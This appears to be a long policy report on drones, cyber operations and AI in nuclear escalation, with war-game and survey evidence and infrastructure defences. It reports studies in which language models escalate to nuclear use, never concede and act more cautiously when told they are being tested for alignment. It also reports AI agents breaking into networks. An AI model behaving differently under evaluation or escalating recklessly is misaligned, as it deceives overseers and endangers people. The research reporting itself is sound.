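The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons of comparable destructive effect. The harm from a swarm carrying ordinary explosives grows roughly with the number of drones. If 1,000 drones could each kill one person and a defence stopped 90 per cent of them, about 100 people would die. That would be an atrocity, but conventional bombs have killed far more people and are not classed as weapons of mass destruction. Combat swarms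 in Ukraine have involved no more than about eight drones, so comparing swarms with nuclear weapons is premature.

A broad classification that put a drone attack in the same category as a nuclear one could also make some governments feel more entitled to answer it with nuclear weapons. Kallenborn's case is stronger for a swarm that spreads a chemical or biological agent, but treaties already ban those agents, whatever carries them.

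### Sabotage as a deterrent to AI projects

Most of these theories treat sabotage as a threat to deterrence, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using it as a deterrent. They fear that the first country to develop AI far more capable than people could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to build such AI, first through spying and covert cyber attacks and, if necessary, through strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

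The mechanism is mostly deterrence by denial. Suppose an AI project costs 100, has a 50 per cent chance of success and would be worth 1,000 if it succeeded. Its expected value is 500, so a government would fund it. If likely sabotage cut the chance of success to 5 per cent, the expected value would be 50, and the project would no longer be worth its cost.

Critics, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves gradually, and a rival may not know when a project has become dangerous. The rival could attack a harmless project or wait too long. Sabotage may only delay the work if the developer has spread its computers across many sites and kept copies of its models.

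The cyber threat has the secrecy problem that Gartzke and Lindsay describe, because a government cannot show how it would sabotage a project without helping the developer stop it. Threats to bomb data centres are easier to believe. Iranian drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf in 2026, but the Gulf states had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start the kind of war that the proposal is meant to prevent, especially if its computers also served the armed forces.

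Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, more openness about AI projects, and data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce the danger of misunderstanding, but the central difficulty would remain, because the threat of attack deters only if rivals roughly agree on how much AI progress is too much.

### How the same tools could stabilise

Trinkunas and Lin argue that precise conventional weapons let governments achieve some effects that once required nuclear weapons. This gives a leader under pressure to respond an option between doing nothing and using nuclear weapons. Cyber operations offer even milder options, because they need not kill anyone and the victim can often restore a computer system within days.

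Schneider describes a large body of research that finds little sign of cyber operations making crises more violent. Researchers have proposed several explanations: the physical effects are usually limited, the attacks cause less anger than bombing does, and rivals often depend on the same civilian networks. Joshua Rovner has argued that states use cyber capabilities publicly with little blowback. Buchanan (2017) rejects that conclusion in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*. Most of the research concerns attacks on non-nuclear systems, so it is weak evidence about attacks on nuclear command.

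Milder weapons reduce the risk of major war only if governments use them in place of harsher ones. Suppose a state would respond to 20 of its next 100 crises with missile strikes, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to a major war. On average, those strikes would lead to one major war. If drone strikes carried only a 2 per cent chance, replacing all 20 missile strikes with them would reduce the average to 0.4. But the state might also use drones in crises where it would otherwise have done nothing. If it used them in more than 50 of the 100 crises, the risk would be higher than with missiles alone.

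Nuclear weapons may limit this kind of escalation. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that fear of a military response limits how much damage states will do with cyber attacks. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that both sides in the war in Ukraine may have done each other serious harm while still fearing to escalate to nuclear use. This is a version of the "stability-instability paradox", in which mutual fear of nuclear war makes smaller conflicts safer to start. Whether this counts as stability depends on whether the goal is to prevent only nuclear war or smaller wars as well.

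Better denial, which means making attacks less likely to succeed, is the clearest route to stability. Suppose a successful raid on a bomber base is worth 100 to an attacker, and the expected damage from retaliation is 40. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the raid has an expected gain of 60 and looks worthwhile. If interceptor drones cut that chance to 30 per cent, the expected gain falls to 30 and the raid no longer does. Interceptors that protect nuclear forces also give a government less reason to launch early. A defence that protected cities against nuclear missiles could have the opposite effect, because it would reduce the damage expected from retaliation and make striking first look safer. Today's cheap interceptor drones mostly avoid that problem because they are built to stop other drones, not ballistic missiles.

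New technology can also help states hide their weapons. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters used lasers, masks and umbrellas to defeat surveillance cameras and facial recognition. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that states could similarly deceive the sensors that search for mobile missiles, or corrupt the data used to train an enemy's AI. Even doubt about a few launchers might be enough to prevent a first strike. Large numbers of small satellites could also make a warning system harder to blind.

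Horowitz considers the riskier possibility of putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft that could patrol for months. These might reassure a country with few nuclear weapons that some would survive an attack. But nobody on board could question a mistaken order or deal with an unexpected fault. Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, although Horowitz notes controversy over how close it is to deployment. He thinks the loss of control would outweigh the benefit for most countries.

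Spying on a rival's networks can stabilise a crisis by showing that no attack is coming, which lowers an exaggerated p in the first-strike condition. But access that lets an intruder read messages might also let it block them. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system may therefore be alarmed, because it cannot easily tell espionage from sabotage.

Drones may also help countries without nuclear weapons deter those that have them. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that Ukraine's success in damaging Russia's fleet and oil industry could make aggressors more cautious and reduce other countries' desire for nuclear weapons. But Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded. Other governments may instead conclude that drones are useful after deterrence has failed, but that nuclear weapons would have been more likely to prevent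 the invasion.

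## War games, surveys and incident data on escalation

In a war game with 580 players, teams took greater nuclear risks when they could hack an enemy's nuclear command system than when the enemy could hack theirs. Many theorists had feared the opposite, that a government that doubted its control over its own weapons would rush to fire first. Surveys and records of real incidents mostly point to restraint after cyber attacks and drone losses, but few if any of those incidents threatened a nuclear arsenal. In one set of simulated crises, AI language models used nuclear weapons far more readily than people did in the war game, but this is only indirect evidence of how leaders would act.

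### Teams that could switch off an enemy's missiles

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) divided 580 players into 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly varied whether each team had an exploit and whether it had a vulnerability. An exploit was a way into the neighbour's NC3 that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch for an unknown time. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour had the same kind of access to the team's own NC3.

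| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | none |
| Neither | 28% | – | none |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, only about nine or ten teams, and all of them had an exploit. This is unlikely to be luck. If half the teams had exploits and the exploits made no difference, the chance that nine nuclear users would all have one is about one in 500.

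The players' written plans help explain the result. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear weapons, 39 of them at least partly by hacking its NC3. Nineteen combined the hack with other attacks, such as air strikes. The exploit made an otherwise even fight look winnable for a while, and many players considered it less escalatory than bombing because it was covert.

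The vulnerability had nearly the opposite effect. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent said after the first scenario that it had made them more restrained about nuclear use, and 48 per cent said so after the second. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

But many vulnerable teams also tried to protect their ability to retaliate by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. One team planned to have its commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, even a non-nuclear attack. Under that plan, a hacker who accidentally disabled the system could start a nuclear war.

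Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence in cyber attacks. This is debatable for teams with an exploit, because the researchers told them in a handout that it had "a high probability of success". The teams without an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence, because a little over 30 per cent of them still planned an attack on the neighbour's NC3 in the second scenario.

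The researchers deliberately tested an extreme case. They think an exploit this powerful is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised NC3 with few backups, the type of network that Schneider associates with deliberate nuclear use. No opposing team responded to the players' moves, so players never faced the consequences of a failed hack. About one in six players claimed nuclear expertise, and a similar share claimed cyber expertise. A real cabinet with specialist advisers might trust the exploit less.

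### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether military planners respond less violently when an enemy shoots down a drone than when it shoots down a crewed aircraft. The 28 participants, all with military experience, formed seven teams of American planners. In every game, a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four randomly chosen teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed plane and the four people in it.

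All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the four that lost a drone did, and they instead proposed steps such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a one in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. This is respectable evidence for such a small study, and a survey experiment with military officers supported the finding.

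Some real incidents fit the pattern of states retaliating less forcefully for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. Russia took no visible action after Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyber attack instead of an air strike.

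Milder responses do not necessarily make drones stabilising overall. Leaders may be more willing to risk a drone than a pilot, so Lin-Greenberg expects more frequent but generally less intense confrontations, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated losses could eventually bring a harsher response.

The main weakness of these games as evidence about mass drone attacks is that the state in them loses a drone rather than being attacked by drones. An attack that killed soldiers or destroyed bombers would cause the kind of loss after which the other three teams wanted strikes. The players were also planning officers, who don't decide whether to go to war, and elected leaders might give more weight to public anger.

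CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS varied what the players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security system, and this had no observable effect on their strategies. Players who have since read about AI agents breaking into networks might react differently.

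Automation may matter more when a government uses it to make a threat. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them. Some vulnerable teams in the cyber war game similarly planned to tell the neighbour that their retaliation no longer depended on an order from their leaders. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, as with the Soviet Perimeter system.

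### How much retaliation the public wants

Kreps and Schneider tested whether the American public cares more about the weapon used in an attack or the damage it causes. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018) outlines a survey about an attack on a US power plant. Its nine scenarios combined three types of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout).

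The researchers reported on the website Good Authority that 42 per cent of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes when a cyber attack killed thousands of Americans. Support was 55 per cent when a conventional attack had the same result and 62 per cent when a nuclear attack did. Respondents were therefore reacting to the weapon as well as the deaths, but it is not clear why. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of how secrecy affects support for retaliation, points out that cyber and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological responses.

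If leaders shared this reluctance, they would be less likely to retaliate for a cyber attack, and deterrence by punishment would be weaker. But 42 per cent is a large minority, and a president who wanted air strikes would have that support before arguing for them.

Leal and Musgrave randomly varied several features of a hypothetical cyber attack to separate their effects. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), respondents chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew, and they treated billions of dollars of economic damage much like several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less. An attacker who caused a long blackout therefore could not rely on a mild public reaction just because nobody had died.

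Shandler, Porter and Jardine surveyed 2,025 people and found that support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker's identity fell. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes the survey. Respondents might, for example, choose between retaliating against China, when intelligence gave 70 per cent certainty of its guilt, and against the United Kingdom, when it gave 40 per cent. A government considering retaliation for the 2026 attacks on American water systems would have faced this problem, because officials only suspected Iran of carrying them out.

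Respondents in these surveys judged hypothetical attacks, so none had lost electricity or a relative to them. Anger after a real attack could easily erase a 13-point difference between cyber and conventional weapons. Unlike the respondents, a cabinet also sees secret intelligence and bears the consequences of its choice.

### Why real cyber attacks have rarely led to violence

In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) were the first to analyze quantitatively how cyber activity relates to physical violence during a war. They used records of events in Ukraine, with additional data from Syria, and found that cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting. In a summary of the same research, Kostyuk (2017) added that hackers on both sides in Ukraine had trouble even responding to battlefield events.

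Those data predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A Carnegie Endowment study of Russian cyber operations there concluded that disruptive attacks may have modestly helped the initial invasion but had done negligible damage since.

Both studies concern wars in which each side already had many reasons to fight. They are good evidence that cyber attacks added little to the violence, but do not test whether a cyber attack could start a war. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that studies of incidents, surveys and simulations found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation in peacetime either.

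Limited damage is the simplest explanation for the lack of escalation, but Lonergan's *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* also emphasises secrecy. If both governments can deny that anything happened, they have time to calm down. An intruder may also avoid breaking anything because that would reveal the intrusion and could end its access to a rival's files.

In *What do we know about cyber escalation*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) draw a more optimistic conclusion from simulations and surveys. They argue that cyber operations give leaders an "offramp", a way to respond to a crisis without military force. The American response to the loss of the Navy drone in 2019 is consistent with their argument.

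These explanations imply different responses to a much larger attack. If governments have held back only because the damage was small, a cyber attack that killed thousands would end their restraint. If they have held back because the attacks were secret, they might still do so after a destructive attack, unless the attacker boasted about it. The Kreps and Schneider survey suggests that small effects are not the whole explanation, since Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for other kinds of attack that caused the same number of deaths.

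*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that whether cyber operations lead to escalation depends on the geopolitical situation. They may reduce pressure between rivals who don't want a war, but trigger conflict in a tense crisis. War on the Rocks similarly separates factors that dampen escalation from those that amplify it. One of the dampening factors it lists is how states have used cyber attacks in the past, which they could change.

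The absence of large attacks limits what we can learn from incident data. Suppose a dataset contains 300 cyber incidents, none of which led to a military response. If the true risk were 1 per cent per incident, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no military response, so the risk for incidents of that kind is probably lower. But if none of the 300 killed anyone or disabled a warning system, they provide almost no information about attacks that do.

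The data also omit secret operations, which could bias the results in either direction. If a government finds an intruder in its missile network, the data will miss a case of restraint if it quietly does nothing, or a case of retaliation if it secretly sabotages the intruder's power grid.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign-policy decisions for simulated countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. These models are now several generations old.

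Three studies from 2026 used newer models. Payne had models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked models to choose among fixed options in expert-written scenarios. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin asked models how willing they were to start a war.

| Study | Models | Test | Main result | Main weakness |
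|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games of many turns | tactical nuclear use in 95% of games | few games, no human players |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 151 scenarios, one decision each | nuclear use in under 2% of answers about escalation | fixed options, no human answers |
| Chupilkin | 20 | 32 versions of one decision | less willing to start a war when told of a test | a war reduced to five facts |

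In Payne's games, both players chose their moves at the same time. Each first announced an intended action and then took one, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not know that this was an accident.

The models threatened nuclear use readily and seldom backed down. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from minor concessions to complete surrender. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's less extreme nuclear moves to that level.

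Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other features. The setup also encouraged risk-taking; in one scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again.

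Payne's figure of 95 per cent for nuclear use is higher than the under 2 per cent reported by Jensen and colleagues partly because Payne counted games, while they counted answers. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game in total. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scenarios, since only Payne's models faced the prospect of defeat and an opponent that kept escalating. Different models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study.

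Jensen and colleagues found more willingness to threaten. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers about escalation, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. The average share was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models often reasoned from them.

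Chupilkin added one sentence to half of the questions, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. On a scale from 0 to 100, average willingness to start the war fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for all 20 models. The probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. Models may therefore look more cautious when they are told that they are in a safety test than they would be in use, though Chupilkin does not treat the result as proof of deception.

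### From simulated leaders to real advice

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models are not war games in the usual sense. War games are used to study human judgement, and the players bring professional experience, attitudes to risk and relationships with one another. In the cyber war game, one player reported that the rest of the team had removed them as head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons, whereas a model playing alone has no colleagues to stop it.

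Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible but hard to check without access to the training data.

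Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with people on the same task, a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models in that study could be more aggressive than national security experts, and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The study used older models, so its results may not hold for current ones.

Even if models are poor stand-ins for leaders, their choices matter when military staffs use them for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A staff officer could still use a model to draft the president's options, and the president might never see any that the model left out.

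Inconsistent answers are a particular danger for such a staff. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave at least one nuclear and one non-nuclear answer to 42 per cent of these questions. An officer who asked once would see a well-argued recommendation and have no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

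Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, so choosing the most consistent model would not solve the problem. None of the three studies covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so a staff using one could not assume that it would behave like its predecessors.

Panda and Reddie think the models are better used to support games with human players, for example by writing scenarios, suggesting how an adversary might respond and searching the notes afterwards for patterns. A bad suggestion would then waste some of the players' time, but people would still make the decisions that the game was meant to study.

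### Calm incidents and dangerous games

Most real cyber and drone incidents have not escalated, but the teams in the cyber war game attacked nuclear command systems, and some used nuclear weapons. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because incident data mostly record how victims respond, and war game teams that knew the enemy could hack them were also restrained. The dangerous plans came mainly from teams that had an exploit and wanted to use it. A government that attacks because it has a secret advantage is not responding to a cyber attack, so a dataset of responses would not include this kind of escalation.

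The level of danger in the crisis also affected how teams responded. When the neighbour had only taken over a region, a third of the teams put nuclear forces on alert, and none used nuclear weapons. After it invaded, 81 per cent put nuclear forces on alert. Most recorded cyber incidents happened between countries that were not close to nuclear war. Even Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers, one of the most serious real cases, left most of Russia's nuclear forces intact.

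Lonergan, who is generally sceptical that cyber attacks escalate, makes an exception for threats to nuclear command systems. The game is only partly reassuring about such threats. Vulnerable teams read in a handout that the enemy could cut off their weapons, but no enemy ever did. The teams therefore never had to decide what to do when their command link suddenly failed during an invasion, with missiles on alert. The scenario also did not include a drone attack on nuclear forces.

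A long record of harmless incidents can also fail to show where most of the risk lies. Suppose 1,000 ordinary cyber incidents each have a one in 10,000 chance of leading to nuclear use, while one crisis in which a state attacks its rival's nuclear command, control and communications systems has a 10 per cent chance. The single crisis carries about as much risk as the 1,000 incidents combined, but a researcher who studied only those incidents would most likely see no nuclear use.

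## The record of protective measures, rules and agreements

Simple measures have the best evidence behind them. Warnings about control screens left open to the internet led water utilities to close most of them within months, and crews working by hand have restored power and kept water running after cyber attacks. Attempts to make such precautions compulsory have mostly failed or are too recent to judge. AI developers' limits on their strongest models give defenders a head start of a few months. Agreements between states depend largely on governments keeping their word, because nobody can reliably check what attack software a rival holds.

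### Taking controllers off the internet

In October 2024 the security company Censys found nearly 400 control screens for US water facilities exposed online. It reported them to the software's maker and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water. According to Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow*, 24 per cent of the systems were secure within nine days and 58 per cent a few weeks later. By May 2025 fewer than 6 per cent were still accessible without a login.

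There was no comparison group of unwarned utilities, but such a quick change probably wasn't a coincidence. IT Brew (2025) reports that Censys also does nationwide checks for the EPA under contract, so the company had a commercial interest in a good result.

That success was limited to one manufacturer's product. In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted*). The US cyber agency CISA asked owners to take exposed controllers offline as soon as possible, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*.

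The EPA says it eliminated 350 vulnerabilities at 277 water systems in 2025, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026). Texas alone has more than 7,400 public water systems. Many of those may have nothing exposed, but at this rate federal staff will visit only a small fraction of utilities.

### Separating office and industrial networks

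An intruder who can't reach a controller from the internet may still reach it through the office network. Separating the office network from the controllers stopped the AI-written login attempts in Monterrey but not Booz Allen's agents in the laboratory, so much depends on how well the owner separates them.

The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed 696 industrial security practitioners in 2026. Of the incidents they reported, 31 per cent involved stolen credentials that worked on both office and industrial networks, and 24 per cent involved a firewall or similar device at the network's edge (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). Separating the two networks does little good if the same credentials work on both. The institute's 2023 survey had already found that owners were more confident in this separation than their checks justified.

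John Strand, who owns a security testing firm, thinks the standard advice is right but underestimates how hard old equipment is to isolate. He told The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, that isolating some systems would cause serious operational problems. Sites with such systems may have to choose between a planned interruption now and the risk of an unplanned one later.

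### Running a plant by hand

Manual operation has worked during real attacks. Crews ended the Ukrainian power cut of December 2015 by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. American water utilities switched to manual operation during the attacks of summer 2026. Neither case shows how long a typical plant could run manually.

The most quoted figure on manual operation comes from the 2026 SANS survey, which asked practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours. Fifteen per cent said they were fully capable, 34 per cent said partially and 40 per cent did not know, as Zorz (2026) reported in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. SANS published the survey on 10 November. A week later an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, cited the 15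 per cent in a report to policymakers. The IT Nerd's account of that report includes the 15 per cent but omits the 40 per cent who did not know.

If every unsure respondent worked at a fully capable plant, the true share would be 55 per cent, and if none did, it would be 15 per cent. Leaving out the unsure group gives 25 per cent. The 15 per cent is therefore the share of practitioners who are confident, and it does not mean that the other 85 per cent of plants would stop.

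The question also leaves out plants that could keep running automatically. A water tank with a working local controller needs neither the control centre nor a person at the valve. But local control would not have helped where the Iranian-affiliated hackers altered the controllers' programs.

SANS separately surveyed senior security executives, and all who answered expected production to continue if the office network were fully compromised. SANS asked executives and practitioners different questions and did not say how many executives replied, so the contrast headlines drew between the executives' confidence and the practitioners' doubts is weaker than it looks. Seven security vendors sponsored the work, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

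In SANS's 2023 figures, 56 per cent of respondents had a documented and rehearsed plan for running in a reduced or manual way. That is a much less demanding standard than two days of safe production, so comparing the two figures doesn't show a decline.

Even 48 hours may be too short a test, since Hinton reports that 42 per cent of ransomware incidents in the survey kept a facility or system down for more than a week. Among respondents whose organisations tested their plans every year, with control systems included, 46 per cent expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. These figures are forecasts rather than measured recoveries, and the difference may arise because better-run companies are more likely to run such tests. Of all respondents, 68 per cent said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put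 it at severe risk.

### Spare equipment and shelters

Utilities have usually prepared to restore service rather than to prevent attacks. Leonhard Birnbaum, who runs the German energy company E.ON, said in September 2026 that operators must assume some attacks will succeed (Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues, 2026, *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones*). Guarding all of E.ON's roughly 2,720 substations in Germany would cost far more than keeping spares for the 10 or 20 that an attack might destroy, provided the spares fit more than one site.

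Poland and the Baltic states have begun carrying out plans that include bunkers, anti-drone nets and stocks of equipment that is hard to replace. Lithuania is building a fortified substation near its border with Russia. The best evidence that spares help still comes from Ukraine, where crews with the right parts often repaired transmission equipment in days. Nobody has attacked the new Baltic defences, so their value is untested.

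### The American attempt to require basic security

On 3 March 2023 the EPA told US states that existing regulations required them to check the cyber security of operational technology when they audited public water systems. It issued this as an interpretation, which avoided the slower process of making a new rule.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in court in April. According to JD Supra, they argued that it was a new rule issued without the required public notice. Water industry associations said that state auditors lacked the expertise, and that attackers could use the results to find weaknesses because utilities have to notify the public about these audits. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) also considered the memorandum inconsistent with the process Congress had set up for water security.

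A federal appeals court suspended the requirement on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Fox (2023) gave the litigation as the reason in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*. The court had not made a final ruling on whether the EPA could impose such a rule. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency still asked states to do the reviews voluntarily.

The closest evidence on whether the requirement would have worked is a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals by the SANS Institute (2025). Regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but almost 50 per cent fewer financial and safety impacts. This gives some support to regulation, though regulated sites may also be larger and richer. The sample is also small. If 22 per cent of respondents had an incident, the rate Hinton gives for that year, the comparison rests on about 73 incidents.

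An audit would have made someone responsible for looking for the exposed controllers that attackers found in 2026, though the controllers might still have remained exposed. Jones reported that support for stricter oversight and more funding was growing that August.

### Help instead of requirements

Since the withdrawal, the US government has relied mainly on voluntary help. In 2025 the EPA announced just over $9 million in grants for midsize and large water systems, covering both extreme weather and cyber security. Divided among the public water systems of Texas alone, that would come to about $1,200 each. The grants excluded the small utilities that are least able to hire security staff.

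Two programmes in August 2026 were aimed more directly at utilities with few resources. DiMolfetta's *New 'Water Watch Center' launched to help small utilities stop cyberattacks* (2026) describes the first. At the end of the month, the White House began the second, Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas that provides free security and AI tools from companies including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, according to Sabin's *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (2026). The pilot will also include assessments and hands-on repairs, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026), which should help more than another advisory would.

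The pilot runs until about the end of February 2027, so there are no results yet. A useful evaluation would count how many weaknesses utilities fixed and how many of those fixes lasted after the free help ended. Specialists quoted in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) warned that federal cuts and uncertain grants were leaving communities more vulnerable.

### Who may bring down a drone

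In most of Europe, stopping a hostile drone has been a job for the police or the armed forces. Utilities with thousands of scattered sites argue that neither can arrive in time. Rugamer and colleagues interviewed more than 30 executives, officials and specialists and found that by October 2026 several governments had given operators some powers to stop drones or were considering it. Germany's discussions followed a series of sabotage attacks, according to *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026).

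| Country | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poland | authorised security units may destroy, disable or take over drones in restricted zones around energy sites |
| France | August law lets approved operators and contractors detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated sites |
| Austria | government announced plans for similar powers in September |
| Germany | interior ministry reviewing how operators could legally take part |

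France has gone furthest in choosing equipment. A government programme south of Paris has catalogued 17 counter-drone systems since the summer, and officials want a newly expanded list of sensitive sites equipped by 2027. These are preparations, and the law is too new for there to be a record of how guards use it.

The main objection is safety on the ground. A drone that a guard shoots down may land on a road or a house, and jamming can interfere with other people's radio signals. Two sources at transmission companies near Russia said operators might hold back until they knew who would pay for such damage, and that it could take a court case to settle the question. In some countries it is also unclear who has the right to order a drone shot down or jammed.

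Whether a guard should shoot at a drone depends on how likely it is to be hostile. In a hypothetical case, an attacking drone would do €2 million of damage, the guard's weapon works 70 per cent of the time, and using it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a €5 million accident. If 2 per cent of drones near the site are hostile, shooting prevents an average of €28,000 of damage but has an expected accident cost of €50,000, so the guard should hold fire. In a war, when 90 per cent might be hostile, shooting prevents an average of €1.26 million of damage.

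Most reports of drones in Europe in autumn 2025 had no public evidence that a drone was present, which is a strong argument for starting with detection and identification. The best argument against starting there is Germany's discovery in August 2026 of an explosives-laden drone near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. Germany blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Powers meant for a single drone would not give a utility the capacity to stop a mass drone attack.

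### Limits on the strongest AI models

AI developers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and restrict access to their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI gives verified security professionals wider access than it gives ordinary users.

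Early access has plausibly contributed to the record numbers of software fixes in 2026, but those fixes came from several models and many teams, so it is hard to say how many would have been made without it. The fixes also protect only the organisations that install them. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind the leading models, and industrial plants each shut down once a year, with shutdowns spread evenly over the calendar, only about 54 per cent of plants will have had a chance to install a fix before attackers can download a similar model. An office that updates every month would have had six chances in that time.

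Monitoring has a mixed record. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 through its own systems, banned the accounts and notified victims, but by then the hackers had broken into a handful of organisations. The Mexican intruder used commercial AI in a campaign that lasted about two months. Detection may come too late for the first victims, but it allows developers to stop a campaign from continuing. Nobody can do this when the model runs on the attacker's own computers.

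The same limit applies to copies of tools built around the models, such as the agent framework in the FBI's November warning. Controls on customers also do not prevent accidents in a developer's own tests, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Restricting access still seems worthwhile to protect office systems, but it helps a rural water company less, because such a company is unlikely to be among the first organisations invited. Sabin noted in October that AI companies and security organisations had begun offering infrastructure operators cheaper help, which could narrow that gap if small utilities have someone to use it.

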